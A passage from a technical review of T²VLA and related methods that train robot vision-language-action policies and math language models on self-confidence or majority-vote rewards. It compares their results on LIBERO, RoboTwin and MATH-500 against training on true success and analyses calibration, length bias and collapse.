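Rollout length may further exaggerate the pattern, because LIBERO rollouts end early only if they succeed. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, notes that a detector could therefore look perfect just by counting steps. To prevent this, it cuts all rollouts of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before comparing them.

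They tested three policies on LIBERO-Long. Two of them, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, output tokens and so have token probabilities to compare. They also ran π₀-FAST on a physical Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. These are the ROC-AUC values, in per cent, on tasks held out from the fitting of the detectors:

| Signal | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀-FAST, simulated | π₀-FAST, physical arm |
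|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 52 | 58 | 47 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 65 | 75 | – |
| Agreement between successive plans | – | 85 | – |
| Distance to internal features of earlier successes and failures | 69 | 85 | 60 |
| Small network trained on internal features | 73 | 80 | about 64 |

Average token probability is the closest of these to T²VLA's score, and it did little better than guessing. For OpenVLA on the tasks the detectors were trained on, it scored 44%, which means the policy was slightly more confident when it failed than when it succeeded.

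Chen and colleagues compared confidence with success for different policies from those in this table, and cutting every rollout to the shortest length discards whatever went wrong later in the slower ones. But the other signals were scored on the same shortened rollouts and still did better. The researchers also tried summing each score over time and kept whichever version ranked better on the seen tasks. At equal length, the sum ranks attempts at one task exactly as T²VLA's average does. Rollout length could therefore explain much of the pattern Chen and colleagues found, and rescoring their rollouts at equal length would show how much. For now, the evidence supports using average log-probability to choose among full LIBERO rollouts from a fairly competent policy, but it does not establish that the score can tell a good movement from a bad one of the same length.

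Francis-Meretzki and colleagues predicted success much better from action probabilities, but they used success labels. They trained a predictor that takes the probabilities up to the current step and estimates the chance of eventual success, which is called a value function in reinforcement learning. Only the last step has a label. Training moves each earlier forecast toward the next one, so if the forecast drops from 0.7 to 0.2 when a cube slips, training also lowers the forecast for the moment just before the slip. With action probabilities alone, the predictor matched or beat the calibration of the *SAFE* detector, which uses the policy's internal features.

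The probabilities thus contain information about success that a plain average misses. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used their predictor to choose among several actions sampled from OpenVLA, the policy's success rate on LIBERO rose by 15%. This result supports using a predictor trained on success labels, but it is much weaker evidence for a reward that doesn't use those labels.

In *AWARE*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty without training labels. Their software feeds camera information back into the network wherever its prediction for part of an action is uncertain. OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 96.9% to 98.1%. However, they set the strength of this correction separately for each suite, and choosing a good setting normally requires comparing success rates.

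### How far off the probabilities are

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four VLAs that output tokens. They covered 22 combinations of model and LIBERO suite, including compressed versions of OpenVLA, with 500 attempts each. Their main measure of confidence was the average probability of the tokens chosen for the first action, before the arm had moved. They sorted the attempts into 12 equal groups by confidence and computed

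calibration error = average over the groups of |success rate − average confidence|

The table shows some of their results. The last column is calculated from the success rates and gives the Brier score for always forecasting a suite's average success rate. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Model and suite | Success rate (%) | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
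|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.2 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Policies can be underconfident or overconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of attempts on the Spatial suite, which left almost no room for overconfidence, so nearly all of its error must be underconfidence. OpenVLA was probably overconfident on the Long suite, where its average confidence was around 0.91 but its success rate was 53%. In all 22 combinations, the constant forecast had a better Brier score than the policy's confidence. The past success rate is therefore a better estimate of the probability that an attempt will succeed than the policy's confidence in its first action.

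Predicting success from first-step confidence is harder than predicting it from T²VLA's score, which covers the whole rollout. Zollo and Zemel also tracked OpenVLA's confidence during attempts on three suites. Calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successes and failures also tended to be widest around the halfway point. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better but made calibration worse. Near the end, even the least confident group of attempts had high average confidence, although almost none of them succeeded.

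That supports T²VLA's decision to average over the rollout and use the result only for ranking. However, the comparison has the same length problem, because Zollo and Zemel matched rollouts by the percentage of their final length. The average for a failure therefore covers more steps, many of them after things have gone wrong.

Some of the calibration error is easy to remove. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced OpenVLA's error on the Spatial suite from 0.088 to 0.053 without any success labels. Rescaling the confidence separately for each dimension of the action also helped, more than using one rescaling for the whole action, but fitting the scales requires labelled attempts. This experiment used 100 labels per suite, far fewer than training on a success signal would need.

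### Why a confident policy can fail

A log-probability measures how much probability one trained network assigns to an action. Keller and colleagues explain that a score from a single network cannot capture uncertainty about whether the network is right. A policy that learned to reach for a bowl in one place may reach there just as confidently after someone has moved the bowl. In *LIBERO-PRO*, some policies kept grasping at the same spot after the target had been swapped, although that test did not measure their confidence.

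The opposite error occurs when several actions are equally good. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot moving with an empty hand, when it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who recorded the demonstrations opened and closed it at random, a perfect imitator gives each option a probability of 0.5. Every such step adds log 0.5, or −0.69, to the rollout's score, although the robot has made no mistake. A successful rollout with a long approach could therefore rank below a failed one with a short approach.

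Confidence is also often highest in the easy part of a task. Suppose a policy averages −0.5 per step while it reaches for the first of two objects, and −1.2 once it handles the second. An attempt that stalls beside the first object for 500 steps scores −0.5, while one that gets much further, spending half its time on each object, scores −0.85. The one-shot policy's failure on LIBERO-Long, described earlier, may be an example.

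Stalling may also explain the poor result for OpenVLA in *SAFE*. In most of its failures on LIBERO, the robot froze or shook around one position in the middle of the task. While the arm is frozen, the policy keeps receiving nearly the same image, and if it assigns high probability to staying put, its confidence remains high to the end. When π₀-FAST failed in the same simulator, its actions were unstable and carried the arm into strange positions, and the agreement between successive plans predicted failure very well. A score that works for one policy may therefore not work for another that fails in a different way.

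Averaging confidence over a whole attempt can hide a drop at the moment of failure. Suppose an attempt averages −0.8 per step for 195 steps and −4 for the five steps in which the fingers miss the cube. Its overall average is −0.88, which is better than that of a success with a steady −0.9. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes this problem in manipulation and replaces the overall average with the peak over short windows, which improved failure prediction on LIBERO. *AdaNav* (2025) reports almost the reverse for robots that navigate by written instructions, where failures had high uncertainty throughout and brief spikes were common in successes too. This may be because a robot can often recover from a wrong turn, while a missed grasp may make the whole attempt fail. If so, someone has to choose how to combine the steps to suit the task.

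A policy can also stay confident after an irreversible failure has made the task impossible. Zollo and Zemel note that it may still give its next action a high probability, since that probability is about the action, not whether the task will succeed.

### Changed scenes and physical robots

Most of these measurements come from scenes like those in the demonstrations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the scenes in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through each attempt. On a physical robot with two Franka arms, they tested towel folding with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table, and spill cleaning with a towel of a new colour.

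Some of the detectors measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were, and another checked whether successive plans agreed. None used the policy's action probabilities. One measure of unfamiliarity was random network distillation, the method used earlier to reward exploration, but here a high error was treated as a warning instead of earning a reward. Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, for which guessing gives 50%. The best detectors averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. Learned measures of unfamiliarity did better overall than agreement between plans, which required sampling 256 plans at every step and was too slow to run on the real arms.

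The physical tests also showed that a threshold can fail even when the underlying signal is still somewhat useful. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold from successes in familiar scenes and then changed the scene, most detectors marked too many attempts as failures, in some cases nearly all of them. Successes in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, so they received higher failure scores than ordinary successes. Setting the threshold from successes in the new scene helped, but someone then has to identify those successes.

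Keller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by comparing the policy's internal encoding of the current scene with its encodings of the demonstrations. The score is near 0 in situations the demonstrations cover well and near 1 in situations far from all of them. Separate scores for the camera image, the instruction and the arm's position can show which input has changed. In tests that changed these inputs in controlled ways, the scores matched or beat disagreement between two separately trained policies as a way to decide which attempts to hand to a stronger policy. The scores need no success labels, so they could in principle serve as an intrinsic reward. But unfamiliarity doesn't imply failure, and a reward that penalised it would discourage new solutions, just as rewarding similarity to a pseudo-expert does.

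There is little evidence from physical robots on whether confidence itself predicts success. Chen and colleagues leave such tests to future work, and on the Franka arm in *SAFE*, average token probability did not distinguish successes from failures. A laboratory could run a first check on its own robot before training on confidence. The German cell's 50 trials, with 28 successes and 22 failures, would be enough if the software had stored the action probabilities and attempts were compared at equal length. The standard error of the ROC-AUC would be about 8 points, small enough to tell a good ranking from guessing.

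## How close does training on such a reward come to training on true success?

A reward that sometimes ranks a failure above a success can still improve a policy, because training averages over thousands of rollouts. The fairest way to measure the improvement is to compare it with the improvement from training the same starting policy on the success signal. If a policy starts at a 60% success rate and reaches 80% with the confidence-based reward and 100% with the success signal, the confidence-based reward has produced half of the available gain. This comparison is possible for most of T²VLA's results because Chen and colleagues took their main starting policies from two projects that trained the same policies on rewards from the simulator.

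### Starting from a fairly competent policy

The OpenVLA-OFT policies come from SimpleVLA-RL, in which Li and colleagues give each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 and train with GRPO. The continuous-action policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, come from *π_RL* (2025), which uses PPO. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The last column is T²VLA's gain as a share of the gain from training on the simulator's reward.

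| Policy and benchmark | Start | T²VLA | Simulator's reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO | 91.0 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 77% |
| π₀, LIBERO | 57.7 | 81.9 | 97.6 | 61% |
| π₀.₅, LIBERO | 77.1 | 85.1 | 98.3 | 38% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five RoboTwin tasks | 37.8 | 59.1 | 75.9 | 56% |

T²VLA improved all four, and in the first row it came within two percentage points of training on true success. It also scored higher than EVOLVE-VLA (95.8%), which gets its reward from a separate model that estimates progress. But the T²VLA policy still fails about three times as often as the success-trained policy, in 2.8% of attempts compared with 0.9%.

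Most of the shortfall for π₀.₅ comes from the Long suite, where T²VLA raised success from 43.9% to 55.1%. The policy trained on the simulator's reward averages 98.3% over four suites, so it must have reached at least 93% on Long. Part of the difference may come from the algorithm, since the PPO training in *π_RL* can credit individual steps and T²VLA's GRPO cannot.

The RoboTwin tasks leave more room for improvement than LIBERO. T²VLA raised success at lifting a pot from 10.1% to 39.8%, and at hitting a block with a hammer from 28.1% to 68.0%. Li and colleagues, who trained with the success signal, reached 64.1% and 87.5% on the same two tasks. Training with the success signal gave better results on all five tasks, by 9 to 24 points.

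Chen and colleagues also trained GR00T, whose success rate rose from 41.4% to 60.9% on Spatial and from 58.6% to 98.8% on Object. The Object gain is the largest in the paper. In that setting, 96% of the high-confidence pseudo-experts had succeeded, so resembling one was a good substitute for succeeding. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, π₀'s success rate at closing a drawer rose from 75.0% to 87.5%.

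The gain was much smaller when the policy was trained inside a world model. Chen and colleagues trained it in OpenSora, a video model adapted to predict the camera images that the robot's actions would produce, and then tested it in the ordinary simulator. Success on Spatial rose from 61.2% to 63.3%, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of a few hundred attempts.

Other projects have gained more from practice in world models. RLinf's *RL with OpenSora World Model* also uses OpenSora, but takes its reward from a classifier trained to recognise success. Its policy improved from 51.6% to 64.5% on Spatial and from 50.2% to 75.5% on Object. RLinf's *WoVR* uses a different video model, with safeguards against rewarding successes that the model generates in error, and reports a rise from 61.5% to 81.5% on Spatial. These projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the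 reward, but they show that a policy can improve considerably by practising on generated images.

The world-model result may also be relevant to the suspicion that rollout length leaks success information to T²VLA. A video model has no goal predicate that stops the rollout when the task is done. If the imagined rollouts all ran for the same number of steps, their length revealed nothing about success, which could be one reason for the small gain. Errors in the imagined images could explain it equally well.

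### Starting from one demonstration per task

The most informative comparison starts from a much weaker policy, which Li and colleagues made by fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on a single demonstration of each task. Three projects report training from this level of performance. These are their success rates on LIBERO, in per cent:

| Training | Success signal | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
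| One demonstration per task, no further training | – | 63.6 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 17.3 | 48.9 |
| T²VLA | No | 84.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 11.0 | 63.3 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | Yes | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 96.9 |
| SRPO | Yes | 98.8 | 100 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

SimpleVLA-RL offers the cleanest comparison with T²VLA, because its reward is the plain success signal, while SRPO adds a second reward for progress. Chen and colleagues also used Li and colleagues' starting weights and the same learning rate, group size and sampling temperature. (The 99.1% in the earlier table started from the policy with 50 demonstrations per task.)

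On the three shorter suites, T²VLA raised success by an average of 21 points, a little over half of the 39 points gained by training on the success signal. On Long, T²VLA lowered success by 6 points, while training on the success signal raised it by 74. Across all four suites, T²VLA achieved about 30% of the gain from the success signal.

The pot-lifting policy started with an even lower success rate, 10.1%, and improved, so a low starting rate can't be the whole reason for the fall on Long. Lifting the pot takes only about 112 steps, while a task in the Long suite can take several hundred. T²VLA seems to work worst when the starting policy is weak and the task is long.

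Even training on true success requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. Li and colleagues found that gains were negligible when the starting success rate was below about 5%. For example, a policy for picking up two bottles improved only from 1.2% to 4.3%. The one-shot policy started at 17.3% on Long, which was high enough for training to reinforce its successful attempts.

With one demonstration per task and no success signal, a laboratory using T²VLA would reach 63.3% on these suites. If it recorded the other 49 demonstrations per task, it would reach 91.0% by imitation alone. With a success signal, one demonstration per task is enough to reach 96.9%. Success checks can therefore save most of the work of recording demonstrations, much more than training on confidence saves.

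### Choosing references by success

In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compare a policy's rollouts with some of its earlier attempts, but only successful ones can serve as references. They wanted to learn more from failures, which all score 0 under the plain success signal, however close they come to the goal.

Their software feeds the camera images from a whole rollout into V-JEPA 2, a model trained on large amounts of video, which turns them into a list of numbers. It does this for every rollout, then groups the successful ones into clusters, so that two different ways of doing the task can each have their own cluster. The centre of each cluster becomes a reference. For each failed rollout, *d* is the squared distance to the nearest centre. With the sign arranged so that a smaller distance earns more, the reward is

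*g* = 1 for a success

*g* = 0.8 · sigmoid((*d*_mean − *d*) / σ) for a failure

where *d*_mean and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances among the failures. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds and the failures lie at distances 2, 4 and 6. The failures receive rewards of about 0.62, 0.40 and 0.18. After GRPO's normalisation, the four advantages are +1.49, +0.23, −0.50 and −1.22. With the plain success signal, they would be +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Training on this reward therefore slightly reinforces the nearest miss and discourages the worst failure more strongly than training on the success signal would.

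The extra information helped most on long tasks. SRPO reached 98.6% on Long and SimpleVLA-RL reached 91.7%, but the two differ by less than 1.5 points on each of the other suites. Fei and colleagues also tried changing the 0.8 weight in the formula. A weight of 0, which leaves only the success signal, gave the worst results, and 0.8 did better than 1.0.

The choice of features matters too. When Fei and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose model for images and other data, training stalled at around 85%. Comparing raw pixels instead of features made learning very slow.

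SRPO and T²VLA both reward resemblance to the policy's own rollouts, but they differ in three ways that affect how much harm a mistake can do. Most importantly, the simulator has confirmed that every SRPO reference completed the task, whereas a T²VLA reference may be a failed rollout in which the policy was confident. SRPO also gives every success a reward of 1 and no failure more than 0.8, so a misleading similarity score can only put the failures in the wrong order. In T²VLA, a near miss can outrank a success. Finally, SRPO compares camera images, which would show the cube still on the table after a missed grasp, while T²VLA compares movements and can overlook such a miss.

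Because of these differences, the 36-point gap between SRPO and T²VLA cannot be attributed to the choice of references alone. A direct test would be to run T²VLA twice from the same policy, using the most confident rollouts as references in one run and successful rollouts in the other, with everything else unchanged. Neither paper includes this experiment.

Another experiment in SRPO suggests that taking references from recent practice, as T²VLA does, is sensible, provided that the references are good. When Fei and colleagues replaced the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert rollouts per task on the Object suite, training took nearly 1.4 times as many steps and ended at a lower success rate. They explain that fixed references become less useful as the policy finds other ways of doing the task.

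### Could differences in training explain the gap?

Chen and colleagues list 300 epochs for T²VLA, with 16 instructions per batch and eight attempts at each, which makes 38,400 rollouts if an epoch is one batch. Fei and colleagues trained SRPO with 64 groups of eight rollouts per step and needed 79 steps on Spatial and 59 on Object, or about 40,000 and 30,000 rollouts. With similar amounts of practice, SRPO reached 98.8% on Spatial and 100% on Object, while T²VLA reached 84.0% and 74.6%. SRPO used far more rollouts on Long, about 112,000, but more practice would be unlikely to help T²VLA there, because its performance was getting worse during training.

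Some of SimpleVLA-RL's advantage comes from its training procedure. Li and colleagues keep sampling until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures, which raised success on Long by about 15 points. T²VLA has no such filter and could not use this one without success labels, so the filter's benefit is part of the value of the success signal. Li and colleagues also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which improved results slightly. T²VLA keeps that penalty to guard against its unreliable reward.

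Checkpoint selection is a more serious concern. Training software saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and researchers often report the best one. Chen and colleagues monitored true success rates during training. They report that the one-shot policy on Goal peaked at 83.0% near epoch 119, and their results table gives 83.6%, so the table's figure seems to come from the best part of the run. A laboratory without a success signal would not know which checkpoint was best or when to stop training.

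Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result. The usual LIBERO test has 500 attempts per suite, but Chen and colleagues appear to have used a smaller one. Of the 25 success rates they report after T²VLA training in their main and additional experiments, 24 match a whole number of successes out of 256. For example, 83.6% is 214 out of 256. Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place would match by chance. With 256 attempts, a success rate near 83% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If ten equally good checkpoints were each tested this way, the best score would be three to four points too high on average.

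That is small compared with the gap in the one-shot comparison, but large compared with the two-point gap for the strong OpenVLA-OFT policy. It also means that T²VLA's half-point lead over SimpleVLA-RL on Object (99.6% against 99.1%) is not evidence that the confidence reward worked better there.

The benchmark's ceiling also makes T²VLA look better by comparison. Policies trained on success score between 98% and 100% on most suites, so further improvement would barely raise their scores. T²VLA's share of the gain might be lower on a harder benchmark. It was 56% on the RoboTwin tasks, compared with 77% for the same kind of policy on LIBERO. If rollout length does leak success information, T²VLA's results would be even lower without the leak.

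Some baseline figures in the T²VLA paper's main table differ from those in other papers and are worth checking before comparing T²VLA with other methods. The table lists OpenVLA at 79.2% on Object and 88.4% on Goal, while Li and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both report these two figures the other way round. It lists VLA-RL, an earlier method that trains with PPO, at an average of 89.6%, while Fei and colleagues report 81.0%. The scores of 91.8% and 82.2% appear in both papers' VLA-RL results but one column apart, which suggests a copying error. These differences don't affect the comparisons above, because the starting figures for OpenVLA-OFT match those of Li and colleagues.

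### Altered scenes and physical robots

Training on success has also improved policies on tasks they did not practise. Li and colleagues took one-shot policies, trained them further on nine tasks of a LIBERO suite, and tested them on the tenth. More imitation training often reduced success on the held-out task to zero, while training with the success signal usually raised it, in one Spatial task from 43.3% to 71.8%.

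Fei and colleagues tested their policies on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and four other conditions. The one-shot policy succeeded in 19.4% of attempts, the policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task in 51.1%, and the one-shot policy after SRPO in 59.6%. When the camera was moved, the policy still succeeded in only 17.1% of attempts after SRPO. In *π_RL*, gains carried over to changed scenes in two other benchmarks, but training on one set of Meta-World tasks brought no clear improvement on different tasks.

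Chen and colleagues report no comparable test of T²VLA on held-out tasks or LIBERO-Plus. T²VLA may not generalise as well as SRPO, since its reward discourages the varied behaviour that Fei and colleagues credit for SRPO's robustness.

Chen and colleagues report no results from a physical robot, where T²VLA would save the most work. Li and colleagues trained on the success signal entirely in simulation, then ran the policies on two physical arms, with 50 trials for each of four tasks. Average success rose from 17.5% with imitation alone to 38.5% after this training. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, but success at picking up a bottle rose only from 0% to 14%. The bottle fell over unless the gripper lined up on the first attempt.

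## Why can training on a model's own confidence improve it and then make it worse?

Training a policy on its own confidence makes its most common behaviour more common. Suppose a policy puts the cube in the container in 60% of attempts and drops it on the rim in the rest. Favouring the more common movement will raise its success rate. If it instead hits the rim in 60% of attempts, the same training will remove the successes. Researchers call this sharpening, and most of the evidence about it comes from language models that solve mathematics problems.

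### A theorem about majority voting

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) proves a sharpening result for majority voting, where a solution earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the share of a model's solutions to one problem that end in the most common answer. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new share is

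*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β = 1, one round of training raises the most common answer's share from 0.60 to 0.80. Each later round starts from the updated model, so the share rises to 0.92 and then 0.97. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if the most common answer is wrong and the other 40% of solutions are right, the share of right solutions falls from 0.40 to 0.20, then 0.08, then 0.03.

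Real training takes only a small step towards *p*′ in each round, so the theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the most common answer stays the same throughout training. The second is that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to *p*′. Without the second assumption, the share of the most common answer could keep rising forever and still level off at 0.7. Under both assumptions, the share converges to 1, and the model ends up giving the answer that was most common at the start.

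The researchers checked both assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per round. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% within 50 steps. So an answer can come to dominate from a very small lead, as long as the other answers are more scattered.

Only a sketch of a proof exists for rewards based on confidence. If the reward is the average log-probability of a solution with *L* tokens, one full update raises the solution's probability to the power 1 + 1/(β*L*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A power above 1 widens the gaps between probabilities. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

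### Rise and fall in language models

The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's solutions agreed with one another more and more often, so its majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

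The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the penalty for drift and the number of solutions per problem, for five rewards. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. Collapse came sooner when the vote covered more solutions, even though a larger vote should be more reliable. Accuracy broke down within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

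The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If the model converged on its most common answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where that answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single solution. But in one extreme test, where the researchers computed the votes once and then made 1,024 updates on them, agreement reached 100% and accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. Something outside the theorem must cause this. The most likely cause is that all problems share one set of network weights, so updates can reinforce a behavior that produces agreement on every problem even if it produces wrong answers.

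Training on single problems removes most of that interaction. The researchers did this for 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. They recorded the model's default answer, which it gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. In 22 runs, training did not change whether this answer was right. In two runs it went from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the most confident of the eight solutions was usually correct during training, even though the default answer was not. Rewarding confidence can therefore correct a mistake, but only if the model is most confident in a better attempt.

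The type of reward affects how the model fails:

- Multiplying the token probabilities together favours short solutions, because every extra token lowers the product. The model's answers became too brief.
- Averaging over tokens removes that bias and introduces another. A solution with 100 tokens at a log-probability of −1 averages −1. If the model adds 300 repetitive tokens at −0.05, the average improves to −0.29. Models trained on averages filled their solutions with repeated text.
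- Majority voting got worse more slowly, as did a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform spread over all tokens.

T²VLA's confidence score is an average of the second kind. Holding still or hovering would be the robot's equivalent of repeated text, if the policy finds those actions easy to predict.

### Why small sets of problems were safer

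Collapse depended strongly on how many problems the model trained on. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds. They also trained the model on the 40 problems from one competition, as a laboratory might do to adapt a model to a test set without knowing the answers. Accuracy rose on that competition and another, then held steady.

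Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to 32 problems with small, local changes to its weights, while training on thousands forces it to change its general behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model supports this, reaching only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

It is harder to explain why the model improved on both competitions after the researchers picked 32 problems on which its most common answer was wrong and trained it on those. After 100 steps, its most common answer was still wrong on all 32, so the training can't have taught it their correct answers. It may have learned something more general, such as how to lay out a solution and finish it.

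It isn't clear which side of this line a robot benchmark falls on. A LIBERO suite is a very small set if you count its ten tasks. But each task has 50 starting layouts, which makes 500 situations, close to the size at which the language model collapsed.

### Raw confidence as a robot's reward

Chen and colleagues ran the closest robot equivalent while developing T²VLA. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long, using the average log-probability of each rollout as its reward. Success rose from 86.5% to about 90% around epoch 60, then fell to about 84–85%. This is good evidence that the gain disappeared. But the final level is only about two points below the start, and this was a single run, so whether the policy ended up worse than before training is less certain, and the evidence for it is weak.

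They attribute the decline to successful rollouts with low confidence. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, with confidence scores between −0.80 and −0.95. A success signal would give every attempt the same reward, so the group would cause no update. With confidence as the reward, GRPO scales up the small differences and makes the less confident successes less probable. This happens more often as the policy improves. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, 43% of groups contain only successes, and the confidence reward provides no useful training signal in those groups.

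T²VLA reduces this problem by using confidence only to choose a reference rollout. Two successful rollouts that follow similar paths then earn similar rewards, whatever their confidence. T²VLA reached 95.3% on the same suite. But GRPO still rescales any remaining differences, and the policy still moves towards its own most confident behaviour. Chen and colleagues' learning curves for T²VLA cover about 140 epochs, so they can't rule out a later decline.

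### When the most confident rollout stops early

T²VLA hurt performance in one setting, where it lowered the LIBERO-Long success rate of a policy trained on a single demonstration per task from 17.3% to 11.0%. In the plot described earlier, the most confident of eight rollouts covered only a short path, and rollouts that went further earned less reward.

The opening of a task is the easiest part for a weak policy to predict. Averaging over steps corrects for a rollout's length but not for how hard its steps are.

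The similarity reward then turns a poor choice of pseudo-expert into a lesson for the whole group. Suppose the hand's position runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and the pseudo-expert moves to 0.3 and hovers there. Five other attempts stall at around 0.35, and their similarity to it is about 0.95. Another gets a little further and scores 0.90. The last attempt succeeds. It spends half of its steps travelling from 0.3 to 1, at an average distance of 0.35 from the pseudo-expert's nearest position, so its distance per step is about 0.175 and its similarity is 0.85. These are the advantages:

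| Attempt | Similarity reward | Advantage from similarity | Advantage from a success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-expert, stalls at 0.3 | 1.00 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Five that stall at 0.35 | 0.95 | +0.30 | −0.38 |
| One that gets slightly further | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| The success | 0.85 | −2.11 | +2.65 |

The update discourages the only success more strongly than any other attempt. It also makes stalling more likely, which raises the confidence of the next stalled rollout and makes it more likely to enter the pool of references. The share of groups of eight with no success also grows, from 22% at the start to about 39% by the time the success rate has fallen to 11.0%.

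Chen and colleagues give two different explanations for this failure. Their main discussion says that the similarity reward turned into noise and the policy drifted at random, while their case study says that the reward consistently favoured stopping early. The difference matters because random errors tend to cancel over many updates, whereas a consistent preference builds up. The plot supports the second explanation, but it shows only one group of rollouts from one task. Tracking how far the pseudo-experts travel during training would help show which explanation is right, since a consistent preference for stopping early should shorten their paths.

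### How good does the starting model have to be?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a minimum level of skill before it can learn from itself. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, looked for such a limit in language models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. These are their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in per cent:

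| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After majority voting | After training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

The smallest model collapsed completely. Early in training, its groups of solutions often contained no correct answer, so the vote could not select one. Yet the second model started with a much lower score, 3.8%, and gained almost 50 points. That score probably understated its ability, because before training it also scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, where the smallest model scored 26%. The starting success rate therefore can't serve as a threshold by itself. T²VLA's success with the weak pot-lifting policy, described earlier, also suggests this.

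The smallest model's score on MATH-500 also dropped sharply when Roy and colleagues added harder problems to its training set. Their remedy starts with easy problems, adds computer-generated ones, and skips any group in which no answer occurs twice. With these changes, the model reached 32.8%, almost as high as when it was trained with true answers. A robotics laboratory could similarly start with short tasks and move on to longer ones, although neither Roy and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this on robots.

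*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* uses the collapse to test the starting model. The researchers trained seven models on majority votes and counted the steps until less than 1% of the rewards matched those from the true answers. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers say that the test needs no true answers, but their definition of collapse requires comparing the votes with true answers. A robot version would similarly need success checks.

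### Wrong votes that cancel out

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is a mistake because training adds up the changes from many problems and applies the total to one shared network. They estimate that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the network in the same direction.

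Suppose a batch has 256 problems and each contributes a change of length 1, of which 0.15 points in a direction that all the problems share. The shared parts add up to about 38. Suppose also that the vote is wrong on 50 problems, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to a length of about √50, or 7. If they all point the same way, they add up to 50 and outweigh the useful part. A larger batch helps only when the errors point in unrelated directions, because then they grow with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful part grows in proportion to that number.

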